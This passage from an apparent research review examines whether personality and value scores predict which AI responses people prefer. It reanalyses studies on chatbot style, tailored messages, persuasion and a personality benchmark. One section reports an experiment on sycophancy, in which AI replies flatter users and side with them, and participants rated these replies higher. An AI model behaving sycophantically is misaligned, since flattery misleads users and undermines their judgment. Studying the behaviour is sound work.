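| Rational | 4.31 | 3.56 |
| Idealist | 3.63 | 4.38 |
| Guardian | 3.81 | 3.63 |
| Artisan | 3.69 | 3.56 |

Yunusov and colleagues measure these gaps with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. They report 1.31 for Rationals and 1.44 for Idealists. By convention, a value above 0.8 is large.

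The paper doesn't specify which standard deviation it uses, but using the standard deviation of the task averages reproduces both figures exactly. Rationals' average ratings on the four tasks were 3.75, 4.5, 4 and 5 for GPT-4, and 2.75, 4, 4 and 3.5 for Claude. The overall averages differ by 0.75, and dividing that by the pooled standard deviation of 0.573 gives 1.31. This compares the gap with how much ratings vary between tasks. It leaves out how much students of the same type vary, so it doesn't show whether another four Rationals would also favour GPT-4. Dividing by the standard deviation of individual ratings would give about 0.6 for Rationals and 0.8 for Idealists.

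Each gap also comes from comparing just four students with four others. Even if 1.31 were correct with students as the unit of analysis, its 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 2.8. With groups of four, a difference has to exceed about 1.7 standard deviations to pass the usual significance test, and neither reported difference does.

A better test is whether the gap between the models differs across all four temperaments. The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough version of this test. If each student's ratings on the four tasks were unrelated, the assumption most favourable to the finding, the p-value would be about 0.08. A student who rates one task generously probably rates the others generously too, which would weaken the evidence further. At least one of the published standard deviations must be wrong, because four ratings between 1 and 5 that average 2.75 can't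 have a standard deviation of 2.30, but correcting it barely changes the result. Comparing only Rationals with Idealists would make the evidence look stronger, but they are the most different of the six possible pairs.

Nobody in the study used both models, so one generous rater in a group of four could look like a preference for that group's model. Luck with the task could have the same effect. On the data analysis task, students who pasted large parts of the dataset into the chat tended to get wrong answers, and one or two such students could lower a group's average. Yunusov and colleagues support their result with an analysis of the students' written comments, but these came from the same students after the same sessions, so they aren't independent evidence. Even if the result were solid, a developer would not know what the Rationals liked about GPT-4's answers.

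*How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction* (Chevi, Inui and colleagues, 2025) varied the style of the answers instead of the model. The nine features it varied included how much information an answer contained, how difficult its vocabulary was, and how friendly, figurative or authoritative it sounded. Ten daily chatbot users completed the Ten-Item Personality Inventory and a questionnaire about their trust in language models. They then adjusted answers to three questions, one feature at a time, choosing which of three levels they liked best. Each user made 60 choices, and 162 of the 600 remained after filtering.

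The researchers analysed these choices with a moderated regression, a standard way to look for trait-by-response interactions. It predicts the log-odds that a user prefers answer A to answer B:

log-odds = β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ γᵢxᵢz

Here xᵢ is how much more of feature i answer A has than answer B, and z is the user's trait score. The effect of a feature on a user with score z is βᵢ + γᵢz, so γᵢ measures the interaction. Suppose the feature is figurative language, the trait is extraversion measured from the average, β is 0.1 and γ is −0.4. The effect is then −0.3 for someone one point above average and +0.5 for someone one point below. If two answers differ only by one level of figurative language, the first person picks the more figurative one 43% of the time and the second 62%. The two people tend to prefer different answers, which is necessary for targeting.

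Chevi and colleagues fitted one such model for each of the five traits and one for trust. Each model had nine features, so there were 54 possible interactions. If none were real, testing each at the 5% level would still produce 2.7 significant results on average. The paper describes 17, far more than that, although it doesn't correct for the number of tests. In one of the 17, more extraverted users preferred simpler and less friendly answers.

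The figure of 2.7 significant results expected by chance assumes 162 independent choices, but these came from ten people who made about 16 each. The regression has no term for repeated choices by the same person. If users differ in their taste for a feature for reasons unrelated to their traits, so that two choices by the same user correlate 0.2, the 162 choices carry about as much information as 40 independent ones, and the real standard errors are twice as large as the calculated ones. About 18 of the 54 tests would then be significant even if traits had no effect. The 0.2 is only an assumption, but the calculation shows that 17 significant results could easily arise by chance.

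Figurative language appears in the results for trust and for every trait the paper discusses in detail. That could also be due to the small sample. If two or three of the ten users dislike metaphors, they will probably differ from the others on several traits too, and the analysis will link that one dislike to each of those traits. Chevi and colleagues call their study preliminary and advise caution because of its size.

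### Shared favourites in larger samples

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two much larger experiments. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them too readily, and also gave participants a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict, such as a family row over a pregnancy announcement, and read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model instructed to do one or the other.

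In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies a little under half a point higher than that of the others on a seven-point scale. More agreeable people gave higher ratings overall, by about 0.15 points for each point of agreeableness. But none of the Big Five traits significantly changed the gap between sycophantic and other replies after correction for the number of tests.

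Before correction for multiple tests, the quality advantage of sycophantic replies seemed larger among conscientious people in the first experiment (p = 0.049). In the second, agreeable people seemed less drawn than others to using the sycophantic model again (p = 0.028). Neither result appeared in the other experiment. A team that had run only one experiment and made no correction might have published its result as a finding about personality.

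Even 800 people is a modest number for this purpose, because interactions are harder to estimate than overall effects. Researchers can use the whole sample to estimate agreeableness's overall effect on ratings. To estimate the interaction, they have to estimate that effect separately in each half of the sample, then subtract one estimate from the other. Each half's estimate has twice the error variance of the whole-sample estimate, and the two variances add when one estimate is subtracted from the other, so the interaction has four times the variance and twice the standard error. Cheng and colleagues' published figures fit this closely. Detecting an interaction as large as an overall effect therefore takes four times as many people, and detecting one half as large takes 16 times as many.

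Still, the second experiment could probably have detected a strong reversal. For people one point below average on a trait to like both kinds of reply equally, the interaction would have to be about 0.46 points per trait point, or roughly four standard errors. The experiment could have missed weaker interactions, which would change the preference only of people with extreme scores. Sycophancy may also be unusually popular, and people might disagree more about length or formality.

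Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback*, compared six designs, and each participant judged several of them. The participants were 321 pupils aged 15 or 16 at a selective Japanese high school, who answered seven multiple-choice biology questions as holiday homework. After each answer, they received feedback that GPT-5 had written in advance. For each question, the software randomly picked one of these designs:

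- **Normal:** a plain explanation of what was right or wrong
- **Keywords:** an explanation with important terms in brackets
- **Actionability:** concrete steps for revising the answer
- **Novelty:** related ideas from university-level biology
- **Coverage:** everything needed to reach the right answer
- **Positivity:** praise and encouragement

The pupils rated the feedback on three-point scales for six qualities, such as trustworthiness and ease of understanding. Normal and Keywords feedback did well on most of them. Pupils were less likely to give the top rating to Novelty feedback than to Normal feedback on five of the six qualities, and they were less likely to find Positivity feedback trustworthy than Normal feedback.

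To compare personalities, the researchers used an algorithm to group pupils with similar Big Five scores. They named the three groups Social (extraverted and agreeable, but lower in openness and conscientiousness), Reserved (introverted and more neurotic) and Adaptable (high on everything except neuroticism). In all three groups, Keywords feedback was popular and Positivity feedback was fairly unpopular. The groups also differed in some ways. For example, Reserved pupils found Positivity and Novelty feedback relatively hard to understand, while Adaptable pupils liked a wider range of designs.

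Furuhashi and colleagues warn against reading such differences as evidence that pupils with different personalities prefer different designs. Their caution is justified because they didn't test whether the gaps in ratings between designs varied from group to group. The groups' ratings did differ significantly on all six qualities, but that test compared how much each group liked the feedback overall. Pupils who describe themselves flatteringly would also be expected to fit the Adaptable profile, and they may rate feedback generously too.

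The researchers could run a proper test on the same data by adding interactions between design and personality group to the regression they used to compare designs. Comparing five designs with Normal feedback, and two groups with the third, would give ten interactions for each quality and 60 in total, so they would again need to correct for multiple tests. But the ratings may be too uniform to reveal much. Pupils chose "agree" so often that a model using all three points of the scale failed, so the researchers had to combine the other two answers.

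Their results also show that the feedback people like isn't always the most helpful. Pupils rated Actionability feedback relatively highly, but 47% of those who received it after a wrong first answer got the question right on their next attempt, compared with 64% for Normal feedback.

### Empathy as a narrower trait

Empathy is narrower than agreeableness, so it might better predict preferences about emotional advice. *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) tested this with an existing dataset in which about 200 people had compared AI replies to personal dilemmas, such as a relative asking for money at a bad time. Each of the more than 1,300 comparisons was between one of eight models and the same reference model. Participants had also completed the Basic Empathy Scale, which separates cognitive empathy (understanding what others feel) from affective empathy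 (sharing their feelings).

The researchers split participants at the median into high and low groups and ranked the models separately for each group. Llama-3-70B came fifth overall but first or second in the high-empathy groups, while Qwen1.5-110B came first or second in the low-empathy groups. If these rankings are reliable, more empathetic people prefer different models from less empathetic people.

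Wang and colleagues give no margins of error for the rankings. The 1,300 comparisons, divided among eight models, come to about 160 each, or 80 in each half of the sample. With 80 comparisons, a model's win rate has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points, even before allowing for people who judged several pairs. Models with similar win rates could easily swap several places by chance. Participants with low cognitive empathy ranked Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral among their top three, while those with low affective empathy put both near the bottom. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of empathy lead people to notice different qualities in a reply. But many people probably belong to both groups, so a difference this large looks more like noise.

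The paper's text also describes British participants as more empathetic than Americans and links this to their liking Llama more and Qwen less. But its table shows higher empathy scores among the Americans, so the comparison between countries goes against the proposed pattern. However, only 26 participants were American.

Knowing that someone is empathetic might not be enough to write a reply they would like. Llama-3-70B used the least emotional vocabulary of all the models, yet participants described its replies as emotionally intelligent in 82% of evaluations, compared with 58% for Qwen1.5-110B. Wang and colleagues think participants liked its replies because they acknowledged the user's feelings before giving advice. A system that only used more emotional words with empathetic users could fail to do this.

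### Values and choices between AI advisors

Only one study appears to have given people a Schwartz questionnaire and then recorded their choices between AI responses. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people completed the 21-portrait questionnaire and read replies to eight dilemmas. Each dilemma set two values against each other. In one, the user had to choose between a friend's birthday party (benevolence) and preparing for a work presentation (achievement).

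The researchers had a model write four replies to each dilemma, each pairing one of the two possible decisions with a reason based on one of the two values. A reply could recommend going to the party because it shows care for the friend or because it strengthens the user's reputation. It could also recommend staying home to get ahead at work or to avoid becoming too overstretched to be a good friend. Participants saw three of the four replies and chose the advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision. The table shows what someone who ranks benevolence above achievement would see.

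| Reply | Decision fits the user's values | Reasons fit the user's values | Share of choices across all dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, to show care for the friend | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Go, to strengthen your reputation | Yes | No | 29% |
| Stay home, to sustain the friendship | No | Yes | 40% |

If values predicted which recommendation people wanted, people should have favoured the first two replies. Together, those replies received 60% of choices, less than the 67% expected from random picking. Comparing the two is also the best test of whether the reasons mattered, because both recommend the same decision. Matching the reasons to the user's values gained only 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −3.7 to 7.2).

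Park and colleagues suggest that people like advice that starts from their own values but offers an alternative to the decision those values favour. This would explain why the third reply was popular, but so would a general preference for that kind of reply. Four of the eight dilemmas set self-transcendence against self-enhancement, and 88% of participants gave priority to self-transcendence, so nearly everyone saw the same three texts in the same roles on these dilemmas. The results would look the same if most people, whatever their values, found the advice about sustaining the friendship more thoughtful.

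Comparing people with opposite priorities would help to separate the two explanations. For someone who puts achievement first, the second and third replies in the table swap roles. Going to the party for the sake of one's reputation now has the matching reasons, and staying home for the friendship has the matching decision. If values drive the choice, the two groups should favour different texts. But only 12% of participants, about 15 people, didn't put self-transcendence first, which is too few for a useful comparison.

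Park and colleagues used the scores to label the replies rather than to predict choices, and they point out that the same value can motivate different actions. The questionnaire is also short, so it may have misordered the two values for some participants whose scores on them were close. Values were most clearly related to whether people used AI at all. People who more strongly prioritised one competing value over the other were more likely to turn down all three advisors when they could consult one on a new task (a correlation of 0.23) or have one draft a message (0.29).

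Other recent studies have used Schwartz questionnaires with chatbot users for different purposes. In *AI and My Values* (2026), 75% of participants thought a chart of their values based on their questionnaire represented them better than one that a language model had inferred from their chats. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking to a language model about a dilemma temporarily shifted people's value scores toward personal interests. If that result holds up, researchers should measure values before participants see any AI responses.

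### What would settle the question

These studies have different strengths, but none combines a large sample with repeated choices by each person and a test for interactions.

| Study | People | Requests or tasks | Did each person judge several kinds of response? | Test for different favourites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yunusov and colleagues | 32 | 4 | No | Separate comparisons within each type |
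| Chevi and colleagues | 10 | 3 | Yes | Yes, but treats repeated choices as independent |
| Cheng and colleagues | 804 and 800 | 4 conflicts; users' own conflicts | No | Yes, with correction |
| Furuhashi and colleagues | 321 | 7 | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | About 200 | 100 | Yes | Rankings without margins of error |
| Park and colleagues | 121 | 8 | Yes | No |

A decisive study could have participants complete full-length trait and value questionnaires, then use the design suggested earlier for testing whether preferences change with the task. In that design, the same people compare short answers with long ones, or warm answers with plain ones, and repeat some comparisons. The paired answers should be equally accurate, and the study should include many requests, because a result based on only three may reflect peculiarities of those three.

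The analysis should use a mixed-effects regression to estimate how much each person likes each feature, then test how much of the variation between people the trait scores explain. This avoids the problem in Chevi and colleagues' study because repeated choices by one person are no longer counted as choices by different people. The researchers should also decide in advance which interactions to test. The table gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between a trait and people's average preference for a feature. The last column applies the simplest correction for running 54 tests.

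| Observed correlation | One planned test | 54 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 180 |
| 0.2 | 195 | 420 |
| 0.1 | 780 | 1,700 |

Research on traits and taste typically finds correlations between 0.1 and 0.2, so a study of this kind needs between a few hundred and about 2,000 people. That is feasible, since Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,604 across two experiments. Adding a questionnaire to an existing project that collects preferences on PRISM's scale would be cheaper.

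A correlation between trait scores and preferences would not show whether the scores help in choosing responses for individual users. To test that, researchers would have to fix a rule for using the scores, apply it to new people and new requests, and compare its accuracy with that of always giving the more popular kind of answer. Suppose the rule selects a different answer from the popular one for half of users, each person makes 20 choices, and any two choices by the same person correlate 0.2. Detecting a gain of five percentage points in accuracy would then take about 380 new people, and detecting a gain of two points would take about 2,400. If a study of 2,400 people found no gain, its margin of error would be small enough to rule out all but very small gains.

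## Experiments that tailor responses to a user's personality

Researchers can also tailor a response to a person's personality scores, then check whether that person prefers it to one written without the scores. A language model can change many features of a response at once, so researchers don't need to know beforehand which feature matters. In the tests closest to everyday AI use, tailoring by personality has had little consistent effect on how much people liked the responses. It has worked better in advertising, where the aim is to persuade.

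### Adding personality scores to the prompt

Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, asked 90 people to judge messages encouraging physical activity. Each participant recalled five situations from the past week and described details such as their activity, their mood and the weather. GPT-4o then wrote messages they might have received in each situation. The researchers used four methods: a simple prompt, a prompt with random examples of other people's feedback, a prompt with examples from similar situations, and a version of the model trained further on such feedback. Each method ran once with the participant's Big Five scores and once without, giving up to eight messages per situation. The model could also classify a moment as unsuitable and produce no message. It produced 2,345 of a possible 3,600 messages, about 26 per participant.

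Hofer and colleagues separate two effects of personality information. The message-level effect is the difference between one participant's ratings of messages written with their personality scores and of messages written without them. The person-level effect is the difference in overall ratings between participants who received a larger share of messages written with their scores and those who received a smaller share. If one participant rates both kinds of message 4.8, and another with a larger share rates both kinds 5.2, the message-level effect is zero and the person-level effect is positive.

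Personality information made no detectable difference to ratings of individual messages on any of the 17 outcomes, and none of the four writing methods did better than the others. Judging by the spread of the ratings, the study would usually have detected a difference of about 0.15 points on its seven-point scales. But participants with a larger share of trait-informed messages rated their messages as more personalised, appropriate and professional, and participants' shares were associated with their ratings on 14 of the 17 outcomes. On most measures of quality, the predicted difference in ratings between participants with the smallest and largest shares was about 0.4 points.

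The share of trait-informed messages differed little, from 40% to 57%, or about 10 to 15 messages for someone who received 26. Participants rated both kinds of message alike, so for the share to affect ratings, the five extra messages would have to improve participants' opinion of every message in the session, including those written without any personality information.

Hofer and colleagues suggest an explanation from communication accommodation theory, which holds that people warm to speakers who gradually adapt to their way of talking. They acknowledge choosing this theory after seeing the results. Participants also rated all the messages in a single session, so the study can't show rapport building over time. The message-level comparison already pooled all 2,345 messages, so the result can't be explained by averaging alone making small effects visible.

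The paper lists several rival explanations. Participants may have formed a general impression of the system, guessed what the researchers hoped to find, or differed in how receptive they were to such messages. Some unmeasured difference between people may also have affected both their share and their ratings, since the shares weren't assigned at random. If all eight versions of the model had sent a message in every situation, the share would have been exactly 50%, so a low share means that the trait-informed versions sent messages less often than the others. They may have sent none at moments when any message would have been unwelcome. Hofer and colleagues found only weak correlations (below 0.15) between the shares and the traits and circumstances they measured, but that doesn't rule out other differences.

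Chance is another possible explanation. More than half the variation in ratings of appropriateness was between people, so participants' average ratings would have had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Even if the groups with the smallest and largest shares each contained a quarter of the participants, the difference between their average ratings would have a standard error of nearly 0.4 points, as large as the effect. This rough check gives far more uncertainty than the paper's published intervals, which exclude zero. The same people gave all the ratings, so the 14 associations aren't independent evidence.

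### Chatbots with a personality of their own

Other researchers give the chatbot a personality and test whether people prefer one like their own. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) sets out two competing predictions. According to the similarity-attraction hypothesis, which comes from research on human relationships, people are drawn to personalities like their own. According to the complementarity hypothesis, they prefer one that supplies what theirs lacks. Either pattern could justify tailoring a chatbot's personality to the user, but developers would need opposite designs.

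Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee ran an influential early test with computer-generated voices. On a book-buying website, extraverted participants had more positive attitudes to an extraverted voice, according to *Eliciting and Analysing Users' Envisioned Dialogues with Perfect Voice Assistants* (2021). Rahman and Desai (2025) note in *Vibe Check* that the effect was less pronounced with text. They also review other studies, with mixed results. One found more engagement when a customer service agent was about as extraverted as the user. In another, by Isbister and Nass, people tended to favour a character whose personality complemented their own. A test of a text-based health assistant found no significant benefit from matching its personality to the user's.

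In Rahman and Desai's own experiment, presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, 150 American participants each spent up to ten minutes planning a day in New York with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The researchers set all five traits to the same level in each version (low, medium or high), using emotional stability in place of neuroticism. For each trait, the prompt combined descriptions of character with instructions about tone and wording. In examples from Northeastern Global News' *People prefer to talk to chatbots that share similar personality traits*, the low version answered a question about cultural activities by briefly suggesting a Broadway show or a museum, while the high version called Manhattan "a cultural playground" and exclaimed over the options.

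The medium version had the highest average rating on every measure for which the paper gives averages. The last row of the table shows how similar each version is to a person with the sample's average scores, calculated with the researchers' formula, where 1 is a perfect match.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, out of 5 | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Human-likeness, out of 5 | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.06 |
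| Enjoyment, out of 7 | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 |
| Trust, out of 7 | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |
| Intention to use, out of 7 | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 |
| Similarity to the average participant | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The medium version scored significantly higher than the low version on these five measures and on likeability, but significantly higher than the high version only on intelligence and likeability. A randomly chosen user of the medium version would give a higher likeability rating than a randomly chosen user of the high version about 68% of the time, counting ties as half. One participant compared the high version to "a teenage cheerleader". Each participant used only one version, so these are differences between groups' ratings rather than choices between versions.

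Users whose traits were closer to their chatbot's also gave it higher ratings, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.30. This is weak evidence for similarity-attraction, as the last row of the table shows. Few people score at the extremes on all five traits, so the medium version resembled its users most. If everyone liked the medium version best for its tone, similarity would still correlate with ratings.

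Rahman and Desai checked this with regressions that controlled for which version each person had used. Similarity then explained only an additional 0.9% to 2.5% of the variation in the five ratings for which they give figures. Trust came closest to a clear result, with p-values of 0.049 in one test and 0.084 in another, but neither would be significant after correction for multiple outcomes. Larger samples might find a small effect. For now, the study supports a moderate tone as the default for everyone, which is a weaker conclusion than the Northeastern Global News headline suggests.

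*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) reports a larger test with 1,000 people in the UK. Participants spent three to five minutes debating an issue, such as higher taxes on the rich, with a version of GPT-5 that behaved as either an extravert or an introvert. Introverts and extraverts rated the extraverted model about equally. Introverts rated the introverted model lower than extraverts did on trust, competence, warmth and satisfaction, which is the opposite of what similarity-attraction predicts.

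Whether a developer could use this depends on whether the goal is satisfaction or trust. Participants' extraversion scores ran from −2 to +2. If the reported coefficients are slopes, as the width of their intervals suggests, each extra point of extraversion raised satisfaction with the introverted model by about 0.24 points. But at neutral extraversion, that model scored 0.23 points lower than the extraverted one, so the two would be equal only among people about one point above neutral. Most people would be more satisfied with the extraverted model. For trust, the introverted model scored only 0.05 points lower at neutral, and the two would be equal at about 0.3, so introverts and extraverts would tend to trust different models more.

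This is some evidence for complementarity, though the effect is small. When Eder and colleagues analysed personality and opinion together, the standardised coefficients were between −0.045 and −0.069 for a model that matched the participant's personality, and between 0.16 and 0.22 for one that shared their opinion. The researchers suggest that introverts may have found it hard to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner, or that people may have become used to outgoing chatbots.

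By contrast, *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (Abukar, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a small study, found that people who were more extraverted than conscientious tended to trust an extraverted assistant more than a conscientious one (p = 0.019). The same link was not significant for their overall ratings (p = 0.098). The 26 participants used extraverted, conscientious and neutral assistants, with a different task for each. The extraverted assistant also wrote longer replies, averaging 146 words against 90, so people may have been reacting to length.

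In Abukar and colleagues' study, trust ratings also varied with the task. Participants gave the highest ratings to the extraverted assistant for planning a holiday, the neutral one for choosing a phone and the conscientious one for checking claims about a detox diet. In this small sample, trust seemed to depend on both the participant's traits and the task.

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, tested many more combinations of traits. They paired 1,258 people with AI partners to create advertisements and randomly set each of the AI's five traits high or low, which gave 25 combinations of a human trait with an AI trait. After correction for multiple tests, none of the combinations affected how participants rated the teamwork.

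Some combinations did affect how other people judged the quality of the ads. The largest effect was for extraverted people working with a conscientious AI, whose ads were 0.39 standard deviations worse. Ju and Aral conclude that neither similarity nor difference in personality explains which pairings work, and that they couldn't fully predict the results. The personality prompts changed the AI's language only slightly (0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations on their measures), so stronger differences in style might have affected the teamwork ratings too.

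### Persuasive messages matched to traits

Trait matching has produced clearer effects in advertising. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had GPT-3 write pairs of iPhone ads for people at opposite ends of a trait. One prompt asked for an ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants used an 11-point scale to rate which ad was more effective, then completed a 30-item Big Five questionnaire.

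The table shows how strongly each trait predicted a preference for the ad written to match it. The last column estimates how often the trait would correctly predict which of the two ads a person preferred. This estimate treats the larger study's coefficients as correlations and assumes that the two ads were equally popular and that scores followed a normal distribution.

| Trait | First study, 120 people | Second study, 471 people | Right choice, second study |
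|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.36 | 0.16 | 55% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.20 | 56% |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.29 | 59% |
| Agreeableness | −0.17 | 0.00 | 50% |

The results replicated for three traits, though the effects were smaller in the larger sample. Agreeableness wasn't predictive in either study. The researchers left out neuroticism because they expected ads written for emotionally stable people to appeal to everyone. Telling participants that an AI had written the ads, or had tailored them to personalities, didn't significantly change the effect.

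This is some of the best evidence that people with different traits can favour different AI-written texts. However, the two ads in each pair came from opposite ends of a trait, which makes the contrast as strong as possible. Most people are nearer the middle and might prefer a good generic ad to either version, but this comparison didn't include one.

Other studies have matched ads to personality without having an AI write them. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, samples of 440 and 804 people rated ten real political ads, which a language model had scored for their likely appeal to people high in openness. Readers found ads more persuasive when the ads better matched their own openness, even after the analysis controlled for the openness scores of the readers and the ads. An earlier field experiment by Matz and colleagues showed ads to more than 3.5 million Facebook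 users and measured what they bought. Ads matched to personality also did better in that experiment, according to *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality*.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) measured changes in people's political views. The researchers gave GPT-4 up to nine demographic and political facts about a participant, such as age and party, and had it write that person a message on one of four issues. Other participants received an untailored message or one tailored to incorrect facts. The figures show persuasion in percentage points compared with a control group.

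| Issue | Tailored correctly | Tailored incorrectly | Untailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| All four issues | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

Overall, correctly tailored messages were not significantly more persuasive than incorrectly tailored ones (p = 0.152) or significantly less persuasive than untailored ones (p = 0.226). Using more facts also made little difference, with each one adding about 0.13 points (p = 0.20). Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the model may have relied on stereotypes of the groups it was writing for, or that the best arguments on these issues may appeal to most people.

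The experiment didn't use personality scores, so it doesn't directly contradict Matz and colleagues. Hackenburg and Margetts agree in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that their result doesn't rule out AI making personalisation work. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, that customised political messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

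### Being persuaded and wanting the message

A persuasive message succeeds if it serves the sender's aim, such as selling a phone or winning support for a policy, whether or not the reader wanted the message. Someone who asks a chatbot which phone to buy may prefer a plain comparison of prices and batteries, even if a lively pitch written for extraverts would make them more likely to buy an iPhone. A developer who chose responses by how much they changed people's minds could select answers that users would reject if they saw the alternatives.

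Persuasion studies also differ in what they measure. Matz and colleagues' participants judged which ad was more effective, a judgment fairly close to a response preference. Hackenburg and Margetts measured people's attitudes after they had read a message, and a message can persuade people who dislike it.

Eder and colleagues measured both how persuasive participants found a model and how far their opinions moved. Participants rated the model as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but their opinions moved further toward its position when it disagreed with them. Part of this difference could be a statistical effect, because people with extreme scores on one noisy questionnaire tend to score nearer the middle on the next, which can look like persuasion by a model on the other side. A model that agrees with someone also has less room to move their opinion toward its own. Whatever the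 explanation, participants' ratings of persuasiveness were a poor guide to how far their opinions moved.

Ju and Aral's pairings affected the quality of the ads but did not clearly affect how people felt about working with the AI. A company could reasonably use personality scores to improve the ads its staff produce, but that is a different use from predicting which responses the staff want.

### Responses tailored to someone else's traits

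Adding a user's personality scores to a prompt may make the response longer, warmer or more detailed simply because the prompt now describes a person, whatever the scores are. Users who prefer the tailored response to an untailored one might therefore have liked a response tailored to someone else's scores just as much.

The control for this is a mismatched profile. The researcher uses the same prompt and model but inserts another person's scores, without telling the participant which response is which. Adding an untailored response allows three comparisons. The table illustrates them with Hackenburg and Margetts' overall results, although they tailored messages to demographic and political facts instead of traits.

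| Comparison | What it measures | Difference in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Own profile minus wrong profile | Whether the profile has to fit | +1.7 points |
| Wrong profile minus untailored | What tailoring does when the profile doesn't fit | −3.1 points |
| Own profile minus untailored | What the developer gains from tailoring | −1.4 points |

Using the mismatched profile as the only control can also mislead. On NATO, the untailored message did 2.8 points better than correctly tailored messages, which in turn beat incorrectly tailored ones by 4.7 points. Comparing only the tailored messages would make personalisation look effective, when the difference came from the harm done by a bad fit. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* also compares ads that match a reader's openness with ads that don't, so its "advantage" is over a mismatched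 ad.

Hofer and colleagues compared tailored messages with untailored ones but not with mismatched ones. This matters little for their message-level result, which showed no benefit from tailoring, but it matters for the person-level association. Researchers could test that association by randomly assigning people to receive mostly tailored, mostly mismatched or mostly untailored messages over several weeks. If repeated exposure to a fitting style builds trust, the mostly tailored group should give higher ratings than the mostly mismatched group.

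Experiments on chatbots with personalities already include mismatches, since some people get a chatbot unlike themselves. Rahman and Desai's study would be more informative if each person tried all three versions and the traits varied separately. The researchers could then test whether high and low scorers prefer different versions, instead of relying on a similarity score that is highest for the most popular version. Eder and colleagues did not test GPT-5 with its ordinary manner, which is what a developer would otherwise provide. Matz and colleagues' comparison needs a generic ad for the same reason.

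Researchers also have to decide whose profile to use as the mismatch. An opposite profile gives the largest contrast. If a user is one standard deviation above average on extraversion, the opposite profile is two standard deviations lower, while a randomly chosen person's is one standard deviation lower on average. Opposite profiles are useful for testing whether fit matters at all. To estimate what a system gains by using the right person's scores, randomly chosen profiles are better because they have the same mix of traits as the users.

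## Benchmarks built from personality and value profiles

Experiments with tailored responses need participants, and recruiting them is slow and expensive. A benchmark is cheaper because researchers can score a new model on a fixed set of questions with an answer key, without recruiting anyone. Models do far better on some benchmarks built from personality profiles than trait scores have done at predicting real choices. Whether this supports using inventories depends on where the answer key came from.

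### The answer key in PACIFIC

Zhao and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could use a person's preferences in some areas of life to predict their preferences in another, by treating them all as signs of personality. Their dataset, PACIFIC, has 1,200 pairs of a preference and a multiple-choice question. There are 120 pairs for each of ten trait directions (high or low on each of the Big Five), spread over 20 topics such as personal finance and gifts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than users, wrote the preferences.

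For each item, Gemini had to write a preference based on a personality profile, a question where that preference would matter, and four answers, with only the first fitting the preference. In one item for high extraversion, the user enjoys live music only from a standing area close to the stage and asks how to get tickets for a city festival. The correct answer is a front-of-stage pass. The others are a reserved grandstand seat, a cheap seat in the less crowded upper levels, and a VIP package with a quiet lounge. A model then rated every answer from 1 to 7 on each trait, giving the pass 7 for extraversion and the other answers 2 each. Finally, GPT-4o-mini removed items if the preference didn't reflect its assigned trait or the correct answer didn't fit the preference best.

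Each test prompt gives the model five preferences from other items and leaves out the one that would reveal the answer. In the trait-aligned condition, all five share the question's trait direction. For the festival question, for example, all five would be typical of an extravert. In the mixed condition, the five come from different trait directions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 25%.

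| What the model saw | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences | 25.75 | 33.75 | 50.50 | 38.00 |
| Five mixed preferences | 29.25 | 29.50 | 63.50 | 61.50 |
| Five trait-aligned preferences | 63.00 | 88.75 | 97.50 | 99.25 |
| Trait labels only | 37.75 | 8.75 | 97.25 | 97.75 |

Real users' histories are mixed and carry no trait labels, so Zhao and colleagues also tested whether software could pick out the useful preferences. With a standard retriever, which looks for text with a similar meaning, Gemma answered 30.25% of questions correctly. After the researchers trained the retriever to treat texts with the same trait label as similar, accuracy rose to 43.00%. They conclude that strong models can already reason from personality, and that the hard part is finding the right evidence in a long history.

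### What the accuracies can show

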